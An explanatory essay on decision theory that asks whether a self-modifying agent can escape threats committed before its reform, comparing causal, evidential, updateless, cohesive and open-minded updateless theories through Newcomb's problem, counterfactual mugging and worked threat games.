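# Open-minded and retroactive updatelessness: can a reformed agent escape commitments made before its reform?

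## Why does a causal agent that rewrites itself stay exposed to earlier commitments?

A causal agent weighs only the effects of its own acts. If others can predict its behaviour, a blackmailer has a reason to threaten it when it will pay, but not when it will refuse. The agent will therefore rewrite itself, if it can, to resist threats. But the rewritten agent resists only threats that depend on the rewriting, so a threat that somebody fixed beforehand still works against it. Open-minded updatelessness and retroactive updatelessness are proposals in decision theory that try to close this gap by having the agent choose its plan of action as if from an earlier state of knowledge. Retroactive updatelessness is not a standard term, and here it covers any scheme in which the agent judges its plans from a point before its own reform.

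### Expected value, priors and updating

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that wins 30 with probability 1/4 and loses 6 with probability 3/4 has an expected value of 7.5 − 4.5 = 3, so an agent that maximises expected value takes it. The values are utilities, which measure how much the agent wants each outcome, and the examples below treat money as if it were utility.

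The probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it takes some evidence into account. To update, the agent drops the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. Suppose the ticket wins if ball 1 comes out of an urn of four balls, and a truthful friend reports that the ball was not number 4. The chance of winning rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and the ticket is now worth 10 − 4 = 6.

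### Newcomb's problem: causal and evidential decision theory

Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, so correlations count as well as causal effects. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed everything the act cannot affect. In the notation of Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), an EDT agent maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility U among agents who in fact take act a. A CDT agent maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set everybody's act to a.

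The two quantities differ in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take box B alone. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) work through a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time.

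An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change what is in box B. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent nearly always finds box B empty and gets $1,000.

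Defenders of CDT know that their agent ends up poorer, but many don't count this against the theory. They argue that the predictor offers good options to people who will choose badly, and that an agent given poor options should make the most of them. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, takes this view even when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. EDT has its own difficulty with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A CDT agent smokes, whereas an EDT agent gives up the pleasure of smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining gives it no protection. Sjölander finds that decades of argument have produced no consensus on which theory is right.

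### Updating and counterfactual mugging

CDT and EDT agents update on what they have observed before they compare acts. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced a case in which doing so loses money in expectation. In a version with smaller stakes, a perfectly honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100. On heads, it gives the agent 1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the 100 on tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement when the predictor appears, reports that the coin fell tails, and asks for the money.

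Once the coin has fallen tails, paying loses 100 and gains nothing. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = 450, and an agent that would refuse can expect 0. (Nesov's heads prize was 10,000, which gives 4,950.) According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents both refuse. Evidential reasoning does not help because an agent that already knows the coin fell tails gets no good news from paying.

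An updateless agent pays the coin-tosser. It chooses the policy that is best by its prior, where a policy is a full plan for what to do in each situation it might face, and it follows that policy even after learning which situation is actual. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) is the best-known version. Whether paying is the better policy depends on the prior, as a commenter under Nesov's post showed by adding a rival predictor who gives 1,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the coin-tosser. If the agent meets the rival with probability p and the coin-tosser otherwise, a policy of paying is worth 450 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 1,000 × p, so paying is better only while p is below 9/29, or about 31%.

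A CDT agent could also collect the 450 if it heard of the deal early enough. Before the prediction, it could sign a contract that makes refusing to pay ruinous, which would cause the predictor to expect payment. Nesov's set-up rules this out because the agent first hears of the deal after the toss. The obstacle for a CDT agent is therefore timing, and the same is true of threats.

### The threat game

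A threatener can commit to inflicting a loss of 10 on the agent unless the agent pays it 1. It makes the commitment only if it predicts that the agent will pay. The commitment is binding, so the agent loses 10 if it refuses.

| What the agent does when threatened | What the threatener does | Agent's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays | Predicts payment, commits, collects 1 | −1 |
| Refuses | Predicts refusal, makes no threat | 0 |
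| Refuses | Wrongly predicts payment, commits, carries out the threat | −10 |

Once the threat has been made, a CDT agent compares a payoff of −1 for paying with −10 for refusing, and pays. An EDT agent that has seen the threat does the same. The threatener makes the threat because it predicts this response. It doesn't threaten an agent that would certainly refuse if it predicts that refusal correctly.

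Refusing is the better policy only if the threatener predicts well. Let e be the chance that it misjudges the agent. A refuser suffers the full loss of 10 with probability e, so it loses 10e on average. A payer escapes the threat when the threatener mistakes it for a refuser, so it pays 1 − e on average. Refusing loses less when 10e < 1 − e, or when the threatener errs less than one time in eleven. In most of what follows, the threatener makes no errors.

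Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a similar game with larger sums in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A researcher has obtained the source code of a wealthy artificial agent that trades on the stock market. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent wires the researcher $100 million within a day, and will release it only when quite sure of being paid. A CDT agent that finds the virus already at work pays, since $100 million is less than $150 million. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more everyday case. A blackmailer holds an embarrassing secret, wants $100 for keeping it, and would not have gone to the slight trouble of threatening anyone who was going to refuse. According to the post, people on every side of the dispute agree that it helps to commit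 to not paying before the blackmailer acts.

### What a causal agent turns itself into

A program that can edit its own code can bind itself much more easily than a human, who has to rely on contracts and witnesses. Suppose a CDT agent gains the ability to edit its code at 7 a.m. and knows that a threatener will inspect that code at 8 a.m. If the agent leaves its code alone, the threatener will see that it pays, and the agent will lose 1. If it rewrites itself to refuse, the threatener will see this and go elsewhere. Because the rewrite causes this difference, a CDT agent counts the full benefit and would spend up to 1 to make the change.

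Soares and Fallenstein show the effect of timing with a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. At time 1 the agent may rewrite itself. At time 2 someone copies it. At time 3 each copy may rewrite itself, and at time 4 they play. At time 1 the agent sees that whatever it writes will go into both players, so it makes itself a cooperator and gets 2. If it misses that chance, at time 3 each copy regards the other's behaviour as independent of its own, so neither rewrites itself, and both defect and get 1. The agent's preferences are the same at both times, but by time 3 rewriting itself can no longer change the other player.

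Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent's best move at time t is to rewrite itself to do, from then on, whatever would have been best according to the causal picture of the world at t. The agent doesn't have to foresee each dilemma and write a special rule for it. Decision theorists use the name Son-of-CDT for the agent that a CDT agent would become if it could rewrite itself freely. Son-of-CDT does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t and badly in those that began before.

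Newcomb's problem brings out the split. Under Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an explanatory wiki, the new agent one-boxes if the predictor examined the new agent. It two-boxes if the predictor examined the old CDT agent and worked out what successor that agent would produce. The reasons lie in the calculation that the old agent makes while it is writing the new code:

1. Suppose the predictor will examine the new code. Writing "take one box" causes the predictor to fill box B. With a 99% accurate predictor the instruction is worth 990,000, against 11,000 for "take both".
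2. Suppose the predictor examined the old code. Whether box B is full, or will be, does not depend causally on what the old agent now writes. The probability is some fixed p, and "take both" is worth 1,000 more than "take one box" at every p.
3. The old agent can write different instructions for the two situations. It therefore writes a conditional rule, with one-boxing for predictions that the new code causes and two-boxing for the rest.

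At step 3, a CDT agent that only wants money does not install plain one-boxing, even though one-boxers get rich. It would do so if it took its choice of successor to settle what the predictor had worked out from the old code. But writing the successor does not cause that deduction, even if the predictor deduced the successor perfectly. The old agent therefore expects a plain one-boxer to give up 1,000 in every such case.

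The exception is also permanent. According to Arbital, any further agents that Son-of-CDT builds inherit the same dividing line, set when the CDT agent first wrote the code. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a defect, but they report that the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time in this way.

### Where the cutoff falls

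The cutoff separates commitments that a reformed agent treats as depending on its policy from those it treats as fixed. Its position is set by which commitments causally depend on the rewriting, not by when they were made, so "before" and "after" the reform are only convenient shorthand.

Suppose an agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m. and faces Newcomb's problem later that morning. The predictor makes its prediction at 9 a.m., after the rewriting, using a scan of the agent taken at either 6 or 8 a.m. According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, the rewritten agent one-boxes if the scan was taken at 8 and two-boxes if it was taken at 6. Predictive accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since a good enough predictor can infer from the 6 a.m. scan that the agent will rewrite itself at 7, and how.

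A causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, explains the verdicts. Two arrows lead out of the agent's 6 a.m. state, one to the scan and from there to the prediction, the other to the rewriting and from there to the agent's later behaviour. To evaluate a possible rewriting, a CDT agent sets the "rewriting" node, cuts the arrow that leads into it, and recomputes only what lies downstream. The prediction is on the other branch, so it stays the same. With an 8 a.m. scan, the prediction is downstream of the rewriting, so it changes along with the code.

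The same rule applies to clones. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the reformed agent cooperates with a clone made after 7 a.m. but defects against one made at 6 a.m., even if that clone later rewrites itself in exactly the same way.

A predictor might work mainly from an old snapshot of the agent but briefly check the new code before it acts, so that the rewriting has some influence on the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, very little influence is enough. One-boxing gives up 1,000 for a chance at 1,000,000, so the old agent will write "take one box" if doing so raises the chance of a full box by more than one in a thousand. The threat game requires much more influence. Let q be the probability that the agent faces the threat if it writes "pay" into the new code, and r the probability if it writes "refuse". The agent expects to lose q if it writes "pay" and 10r if it writes "refuse". A CDT agent therefore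 writes "refuse" only if r is less than a tenth of q, which means that writing "refuse" instead of "pay" must prevent more than nine in ten of the threats.

### A threat committed the day before

On Monday the threatener obtains a copy of a CDT agent's code. It predicts that the agent will pay and binds itself to inflict a loss of 10 on the agent on Thursday unless the agent has paid it 1 by then. On Tuesday the agent rewrites itself, knowing that someone may already have made such a commitment. The demand arrives on Wednesday.

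When the agent writes its new code on Tuesday, it must decide how its successor should respond to threats committed on Monday. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that such a threat exists. Nothing it writes on Tuesday can cause that probability to change, so q and r are both 0.4. The expected loss is 0.4 if the successor pays and 4 if it refuses. The agent therefore writes "pay" for threats committed on Monday and "refuse" for threats from anyone who inspects the new code. When the demand arrives on Wednesday, the successor recognizes it as a Monday threat and pays 1.

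The threatener would have been right to expect payment whether or not it foresaw the reform, because the old agent and the new agent both pay. Had the agent been one that would refuse on Wednesday, an accurate threatener would have predicted this on Monday and made no threat, and the agent would have lost nothing. The agent knows this on Tuesday, when it rewrites itself. But it also knows that Monday's prediction has already been made, so if there is a threat, the causal effect of an instruction to refuse would be to increase its loss from 1 to 10.

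Left to itself, then, the agent will even pay to keep the weakness. If it is certain on Tuesday that the threat exists, and somebody proposes to install unconditional refusal in its code, it will pay up to 9 to stop them. Soares and Fallenstein reach the corresponding result in their Retro Blackmail problem, where the researcher with the virus has the agent's original source code and the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to strike. On one way of drawing the causal graph, the agent would pay $49 million to avoid being modified to refuse.

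The agent also stays exposed to threats that someone commits to after Tuesday. The threatener can keep Monday's copy of the code, wait a year, and then run its prediction and commit. Although this commitment comes after the reform, it is based on a copy that the reform did not affect, so the successor treats the commitment as fixed and pays. Anyone who holds the original code can do this at any later date.

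## What does it mean to choose as if from an earlier standpoint?

On Tuesday the causal agent writes "pay" into its code for threats that somebody committed to on Monday. If it had rewritten itself on Sunday, before anyone copied its code, it would have written "refuse" and lost nothing. Several decision theorists propose that on Wednesday the agent should act as it would have chosen to at an earlier point like Sunday, even if it had no chance to choose then. An agent's standpoint is the state of knowledge from which it judges its policies. The proposals differ over how early the standpoint should be and what the agent may treat as depending on its policy.

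### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, approaches the idea through agents that cannot bind themselves, that is, commit irrevocably to a future course of action. In one of his examples, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting the one in front of her leaves her slightly better off, so she accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after 100 pieces, she would end with almost 1.

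Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who presented this case in 2004, blame Eve's inability to bind herself rather than her decision theory. Meacham disagrees, because an agent that cannot bind itself can still do well under a different rule. His rule is to do whatever one would have bound oneself to do at the outset.

Meacham states the rule in terms of comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy is a policy that specifies an act for every combination of beliefs, utilities and available options. The value of a strategy s is

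CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w), summed over all possible worlds w,

where ic stands for the agent's initial credences (its degrees of belief at the outset) and iu for its initial utilities. The expression ic(w : s) is a placeholder. An evidential agent fills it with its initial credence in w given that it follows s. A causal agent fills it with its initial credence that w would come about if it followed s. Cohesive decision theory therefore has a causal version as well as an evidential one. In both, the agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act that this strategy specifies for its present situation. Meacham called the rule "committal" in the 2009 draft and "cohesive" in the paper he published in 2010.

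A cohesive agent doesn't need willpower, foresight or a past commitment. It still uses what it has learned, because its strategy can include conditional instructions such as "carry an umbrella if you believe that it is raining". The agent follows the strategy determined by its initial credences, using its present beliefs to work out which part applies.

Meacham leaves open what the initial credences are. They could be the first beliefs the agent actually had, the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence, or the first beliefs of an ideal subject in its place. He also gives a variant for an agent that is unsure what its initial credences were. Such an agent uses its present utilities to score each strategy under every candidate set of credences, then averages the scores, weighting each by how likely it now thinks that candidate is.

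The causal version has a limit that matters for threats. Meacham describes a Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born. A causal agent that can bind itself from its first moment takes both boxes and gets $1,000, because it cannot influence the prediction. A causal cohesive agent follows the strategy that such an agent would have bound itself to, so it also takes both boxes. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) summarises the theory as doing what you would have bound yourself to do at the beginning of your life and before any predictions. If the prediction came before the agent's life began, no standpoint meets both conditions, and the causal version's advice depends on which condition the agent keeps. The evidential version takes one box either way, because following a one-box strategy is good evidence that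 the predictor predicted one-boxing, no matter when it made the prediction.

Meacham admits that such rules have odd consequences of their own, because they score a strategy on the assumption that the agent will stick to it. Under these rules, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking there should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. This is less of a problem for a program that can rewrite itself and check the result.

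### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposes a similar rule for computer programs. A program with source code S receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The program works out what would follow if S returned Y on input X. Any other program that runs S on X would then also receive Y, as would a program that uses a different but logically equivalent procedure. Dai treats the physical world as another program that contains S. A predictor that simulates the agent is part of that world, so the agent's output determines what the simulation returns.

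The agent does not know which program describes its world, so it carries a list of candidates. For each possible output Y it forms a probability distribution P_Y over E, where E is a full account of how all the candidate programs run. It then returns the output that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E), summed over all E.

Dai works through counterfactual mugging in this way. In his version, the agent starts with 100, and the predictor asks for the 100 on heads instead of tails. The prize is 10,000. When the agent sees heads, it compares two outputs. "Give" leaves it with 0 in the heads run and 10,100 in the tails run, an average of 5,050. "Refuse" leaves it with 100 in both. The agent therefore gives, even though it knows the coin landed heads.

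The agent never updates, so it never lowers the probability of the worlds that its input excludes. Most of these worlds don't affect its choice, because a world that does not depend on what S returns for X adds the same amount to the value of every output. Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to show that the agent still learns from experience. Before each draw, made without replacement, the agent states the probability of red and receives a score for accuracy. The best output is the share of red balls among those left, which is 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and so on. A Bayesian who updates after every draw gives the same answers. The two differ only when the agent's response to X makes a difference in worlds where X never occurs.

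Dai's original theory, now called UDT 1.0, chooses the response to each observation separately, which can make an agent fail to coordinate with itself. *Updateless Decision Theory*, the LessWrong wiki's entry, gives an example in which someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent sees heads and thinks there is a probability c that it would have chosen $10 on tails. The expected value is 10c for choosing $10 and 20(1 − c) for choosing $20, so the agent settles for $10 whenever c is above 2/3.

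Dai corrected this in February 2010 with UDT 1.1, in which the agent evaluates whole policies. It finds that "$10 on both" is worth 10, "$20 on both" is worth 20, and each of the mixed policies is worth 0, so it takes $20 whichever way the coin lands. If S(o) = a means that the agent's program returns a when it observes o, the rules compare as follows:

- EDT: choose the act a that maximises E(U | A = a, O = o).
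- UDT 1.0: choose the act a that maximises E(U | S(o) = a).
- UDT 1.1: choose the policy π that maximises E(U | S = π), then perform π(o).

UDT formulas compute expected utility from the prior. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where M(f, E) is the probability that E results if the program implements f. The calculation does not use the program's input, so a program that remembers the best policy never has to repeat the calculation.

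UDT 1.1 clearly determines how an agent should respond to threats when the prior comes from before Monday. Suppose this prior assigns a 40% chance that an accurate threatener will obtain the agent's code on Monday and threaten the agent if it would pay. It also assigns a 30% chance that a different threatener will do the same with the agent's new code after Tuesday.

| Response to Monday's threats | Response to later threats | Expected loss |
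| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Pay | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Pay | Refuse | 0.4 |
| Refuse | Pay | 0.3 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0 |

Son-of-CDT follows the policy in the second row. A UDT 1.1 agent can choose that policy too, but it finds the one in the last row better and refuses both threats.

These calculations assume that the agent can work out what follows from its program having a certain output. Dai leaves this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" and calls it an open problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe one way to do it. The agent searches for formal proofs, in a system such as Peano arithmetic, of statements of the form "if this program selects policy π, the resulting utility is u". Nobody has to tell the agent where its copies and simulations are, because it will find them through proofs that start from a description of its code. The main difference between Meacham's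 theory and Dai's is that Meacham's cohesive agents do not reason about their own code in this way.

### Standpoints that nobody ever occupied

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the common idea more loosely, as following the policy you would have wanted to commit to from some epistemic position that "forgets" things you now know. The agent need not ever have been in this position. In counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of the deal after the toss, and it never knows the terms without also knowing the result. To judge the policy of paying, it has to imagine knowing the terms but not the result.

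Monday's threat can require the same kind of construction. On Sunday the agent may have had no idea that anyone could copy its code, so its actual beliefs that day are no help in evaluating threats. The agent then either takes a standpoint it never occupied or revises its old prior to include the new possibility, as open-minded updatelessness requires.

Carlsmith also points out that an agent can get some of the benefits without believing that it controls the past. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its prediction, a causal agent wants to be committed to taking one box, for ordinary causal reasons. If the agent later acts on the policy it would have wanted then, it takes one box, and it does so only because it is choosing from the earlier standpoint.

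How far back should the agent go? Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, put the question to many updateless decision theorists over a week and found no agreement. The possible answers, from the latest standpoint to the earliest, are these:

1. **The moment of reform.** The agent sets aside only what it has learned since it rewrote itself. Son-of-CDT does this, and it refuses threats that depend on the new code.
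2. **The agent's first beliefs.** The agent sets aside everything it has learned since it began to run. Wyeth suggests a slightly later variant, from a time when the agent knew the basic facts about the universe.
3. **A prior from before its creation.** The agent judges policies without assuming that anyone built it. Wyeth takes this to be the strong and perhaps the original view. The reason for going back so far is that other agents may have reasoned about the code when deciding whether to create it.
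4. **A state before certain computations.** The agent also sets aside the results of some calculations, even ones it has carried out. Carlsmith's version of counterfactual mugging depends on whether some digit of pi is odd or even. A predictor asks for $1,000 if it is odd, and gives $1,000,000 if it is even and the agent would have paid. An agent that has worked out the digit pays only if it reasons as though it had not.

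A comment under Dai's post gives another form of the third answer, in which the program does what its creator would want it to do. The program imagines that its creator had unlimited time to write down the best response to every possible input, and it looks up the entry for the input it has received. The best response is judged by the creator's beliefs at the time of coding.

Wyeth argues that an agent can't make all its commitments at an early standpoint, because no agent can think through every possible commitment at birth. It can instead choose retroactively when a situation arises, after it has had time to see which commitments were valuable. He also thinks that early standpoints are dangerous, since an agent that was once wrong about the world, or about mathematics, may follow a bad strategy forever. How serious this danger is depends on the prior.

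### Rewinding beliefs and rewinding dependence

An earlier standpoint can change what the agent believes, and it can change what the agent treats as depending on its policy. These are separate changes. To see this, take the formula for causal expected utility that Isaacs and Levinstein use, with a policy π in place of an act:

V(π) = Σ Pr(K) × Σ Pr(C | K, π) × u(K, C, π), where the outer sum runs over K and the inner one over C.

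K covers what the agent's choice does not influence, and C covers what it does. An evidential agent uses the same formula but replaces Pr(K) with Pr(K | π), so that the choice counts as evidence about K. Rewinding beliefs means replacing the probabilities Pr with earlier ones. Rewinding dependence means moving some item, such as Monday's threat, from K to C, or letting its probability vary with π. Isaacs and Levinstein note that functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's alternative to CDT, keeps the causal formula and changes only what goes in K and what goes in C. The functional agent takes the influence to come from its decision procedure rather than its physical act, so an accurate prediction of that procedure belongs in C.

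*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* similarly separates what we suppose when we consider a policy from how choices made before receiving information should relate to choices made afterwards. These two axes are not fully independent, because some positions on one rule out positions on the other.

In the threat game, an agent that faces a threat loses 1 if it pays and 10 if it refuses. Suppose first that the agent rewinds only its beliefs. Let q be the probability of a threat at the earlier standpoint, the same whatever policy the agent considers. The expected loss is q from a policy of paying and 10q from a policy of refusing, so paying is better whenever q is above zero, and the policies tie at zero. Rewinding beliefs alone can therefore never favour refusal, whether the agent uses its probability from Wednesday (1), from Tuesday (0.4), or from a time when threats seemed very unlikely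 (say 0.05).

Now suppose that the probability of a threat depends on the policy, and is q if the agent would pay and r if it would refuse. The comparison is then the one that a causal agent makes when it rewrites itself, and refusing is better when

10r < q.

If a payer faces a threat with probability 0.05, refusing has the lower expected loss when the probability r of a threat against a refuser is below 0.005. At r = 0.002, the refuser expects to lose 0.02 and the payer 0.05. A causal agent that rewrites itself counts only threats that the rewriting can cause or prevent, but here the inequality applies to any threat that the agent treats as depending on its policy, including Monday's. The derivation shows that refusal is not better from any standpoint unless the agent treats Monday's threat this way, but it doesn't show that the agent ought to do so.

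Causal and evidential agents differ in what creates the dependence. For a causal agent, the dependence exists only if it treats its policy as chosen before the threatener copies the code. From Sunday's standpoint, the choice causes the copy to contain one policy or the other, so r differs from q. If the agent recalls Sunday's beliefs but still evaluates the causal effects of a choice made on Tuesday, r equals q and it pays. However early the standpoint, someone may have predicted the agent from facts already in place, and a causal agent treats such predictions as fixed. Setting aside a calculation, as in the fourth answer above, doesn't help it either, because not knowing a result gives it no new causal influence.

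For an evidential agent, the correlation between its policy and the threatener's prediction is enough to make the probability of a threat depend on the policy, no matter when the prediction was made. But once the agent has seen the threat, that probability is 1 under either policy, so the correlation no longer helps. The agent must therefore rewind its beliefs to a state in which it did not know whether there was a threat. This alone makes the probability depend on its policy again.

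Causal and evidential agents also choose differently in counterfactual mugging. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a causal agent will not commit to paying once the predictor has copied it, even if it has yet to learn how the coin fell, because it regards the prediction as settled. If the agent would pay 100 on one side of the coin and could receive 1,000 on the other, committing loses it 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average, whatever the probability that the predictor expects payment. An evidential agent that sees its choice as correlated with the prediction commits at that point, because it expects to gain 450.

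An agent could also keep its present beliefs and change only what it treats as depending on its choice. Some defenders of functional decision theory reason this way about accurate predictors. They say that when the agent imagines refusing, it should imagine that the threatener foresaw the refusal and made no threat, even though it remembers receiving one. An agent that reasons this way refuses Monday's threat. The method fails in counterfactual mugging, because the coin does not depend on the agent's policy. An agent that knows the coin fell tails sees only the loss of 100, so to pay, it must also return to the beliefs it held before the toss.

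Rewinding beliefs can sometimes protect an evidential agent from a false dependence. Isaacs and Levinstein mention Soares and Fallenstein's XOR Blackmail case. A predictor learns whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. It sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these is true: you have termites, or you would pay on receiving the letter. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because any recipient that pays has no termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. Judged from before the letter, a policy of paying loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, and a policy of refusing loses $10,000. The policy affects whether the letter arrives but not whether you have termites, so an agent that evaluates it from the earlier standpoint refuses.

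### Are acts and policies rival answers?

On Wednesday the agent knows that it loses 1 if it pays and 10 if it refuses. The philosopher William MacAskill defends a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. Refusing Monday's threat violates this principle.

One response is that updateless theories and CDT do not really conflict, since they evaluate different things. MacAskill's global version of CDT assesses acts and character separately. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can be the right act even if the right sort of person to be is a cooperator. On this view, paying the threatener on Wednesday is the right act, but being a refuser is the right policy. Daniel Herrmann similarly holds that UDT applies the evidential standard to policies, while EDT applies it to acts, so the two naturally give different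 answers. Wyeth likewise distinguishes theories of action, of policy and of agents.

Carlsmith suspects much of the remaining disagreement is about words. Everyone accepts that it is better to be the kind of agent that resists threats, and that an agent should commit to resisting if it can do so in time. The remaining question is whether to call the later refusal "rational". But he also thinks an agent can feel a real conflict, because on Wednesday it has to do one thing or the other, and the distinction between acts and policies does not settle which.

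Meacham considers the more direct objection that a reasonable agent acts on its present credences, not its initial ones. He replies that this begs the question. If acting reasonably means maximising expected utility by one's present credences, the objector has assumed standard decision theory. If it means doing whatever cohesive decision theory recommends, the cohesive agent already acts reasonably by its present credences, because its strategy takes them into account.

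Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of agents, argued in February 2026 that the peaceful division between acts and policies fails. His argument depends on how he defines a decision problem. Many philosophers treat it as a decision-point, meaning an agent's beliefs and a set of available acts. Demski defines it as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. The function can run the procedure at several decision-points, including hypothetical ones that a predictor considers. You evaluate a procedure by putting it into the function and seeing how well it does on average.

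This definition shows when a procedure does not fit a problem. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is strong evidence of a lesion. But an agent that always follows CDT smokes whether or not it has the lesion, so its smoking is no evidence of one. If it knows that it follows CDT, it cannot believe that the statistics apply to it. Demski concludes that nobody can consistently put a CDT agent into the problem. By contrast, there is a mechanical way to put any procedure into Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor works out what the procedure would do on seeing the large box full, fills that box if the procedure would leave the small one, and then lets the procedure choose.

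Demski makes this precise with observation calibration. A decision problem is observation-calibrated for a procedure if, whenever the problem consults the procedure with an observation, the beliefs it supplies match the true probabilities given that observation in the worlds that result from using the procedure. The condition doesn't restrict the beliefs supplied with an observation that never occurs in those worlds, so a predictor may ask what the agent would do on seeing something the agent will never see.

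The threat game satisfies this condition. The function takes as input what the procedure would do if threatened. If it would pay, the threatener makes the threat and the agent loses 1. If it would refuse, the threatener makes no threat and the agent loses nothing. A refuser meets the threat only inside the threatener's calculation, so calibration doesn't constrain its beliefs there. Refusing has the better average, and by Demski's standard it is the better procedure, not just the answer to another question. That standard also favours taking one transparent box and paying the coin-tosser.

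He also argues from what an agent is. An animal's parts, such as a heart, a shark's skin or a chinchilla's teeth, serve a purpose that the rest of the animal shares, and an agent's decisions at different times should likewise serve a shared purpose. A theory that tells the agent to refuse on Sunday and to undo that choice on Wednesday makes one part of the agent work against another, which good advice would not do.

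Demski does not claim that this settles the question in favour of UDT. He describes a rival condition, subjective-state calibration, under which the agent's beliefs must also be accurate when a predictor is imagining it. The agent must then allow that it may be inside a prediction, and this condition favours theories that update. He also allows that an agent might care only about the world it is in, in which case it could reasonably decline to pay the coin-tosser. UDT is optimal for an observation-calibrated problem only if the agent has the right prior for that problem, which the problem does not supply. An EDT agent needs only its present beliefs, and a CDT agent needs those and causal information.

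A reformed agent faces a further difficulty, because two different functions can describe Monday's threat. In the first, the threatener consults the same procedure that responds on Wednesday. In the second, the threatener has already predicted payment from the old code, and the new procedure runs only on Wednesday. A payer loses 1 under either function, but a refuser loses nothing under the first and 10 under the second. Demski's definition ranks procedures once somebody has written the function, but it includes no rule for choosing the function. A causal agent on Tuesday will choose the second, since the prediction is then in the past, while an agent that judges its policy from Sunday will choose the first.

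## How does open-minded updatelessness work?

An agent that goes back to its Sunday beliefs may find nothing in them about Monday's threat. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that the agent work out what probabilities it should have assigned at the outset to everything it can think of now, and then follow the policy that is best by those probabilities. They had in mind advanced AI systems, which might rush to make commitments ahead of their rivals without first thinking of everything that mattered.

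### Uncertainty and awareness growth

An uncertain agent has a list of possibilities and doesn't know which is actual. Awareness growth adds a possibility to the list. A board game player who wonders which card her opponent holds is uncertain in this sense. If she then discovers a rule she had never heard of, her awareness has grown. According to Steele and Stefansson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, an agent doesn't control which contingencies it is aware of at a given time, so any growth takes it by surprise.

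Updating cannot handle this kind of change because it only redistributes probability among the possibilities already on the list. Suppose an agent assigns 0.7 to X and 0.3 to Y, and then thinks of Z. Whatever it learns, updating still divides all the probability between X and Y, or is undefined if the evidence excludes both. The agent needs a new prior over X, Y and Z.

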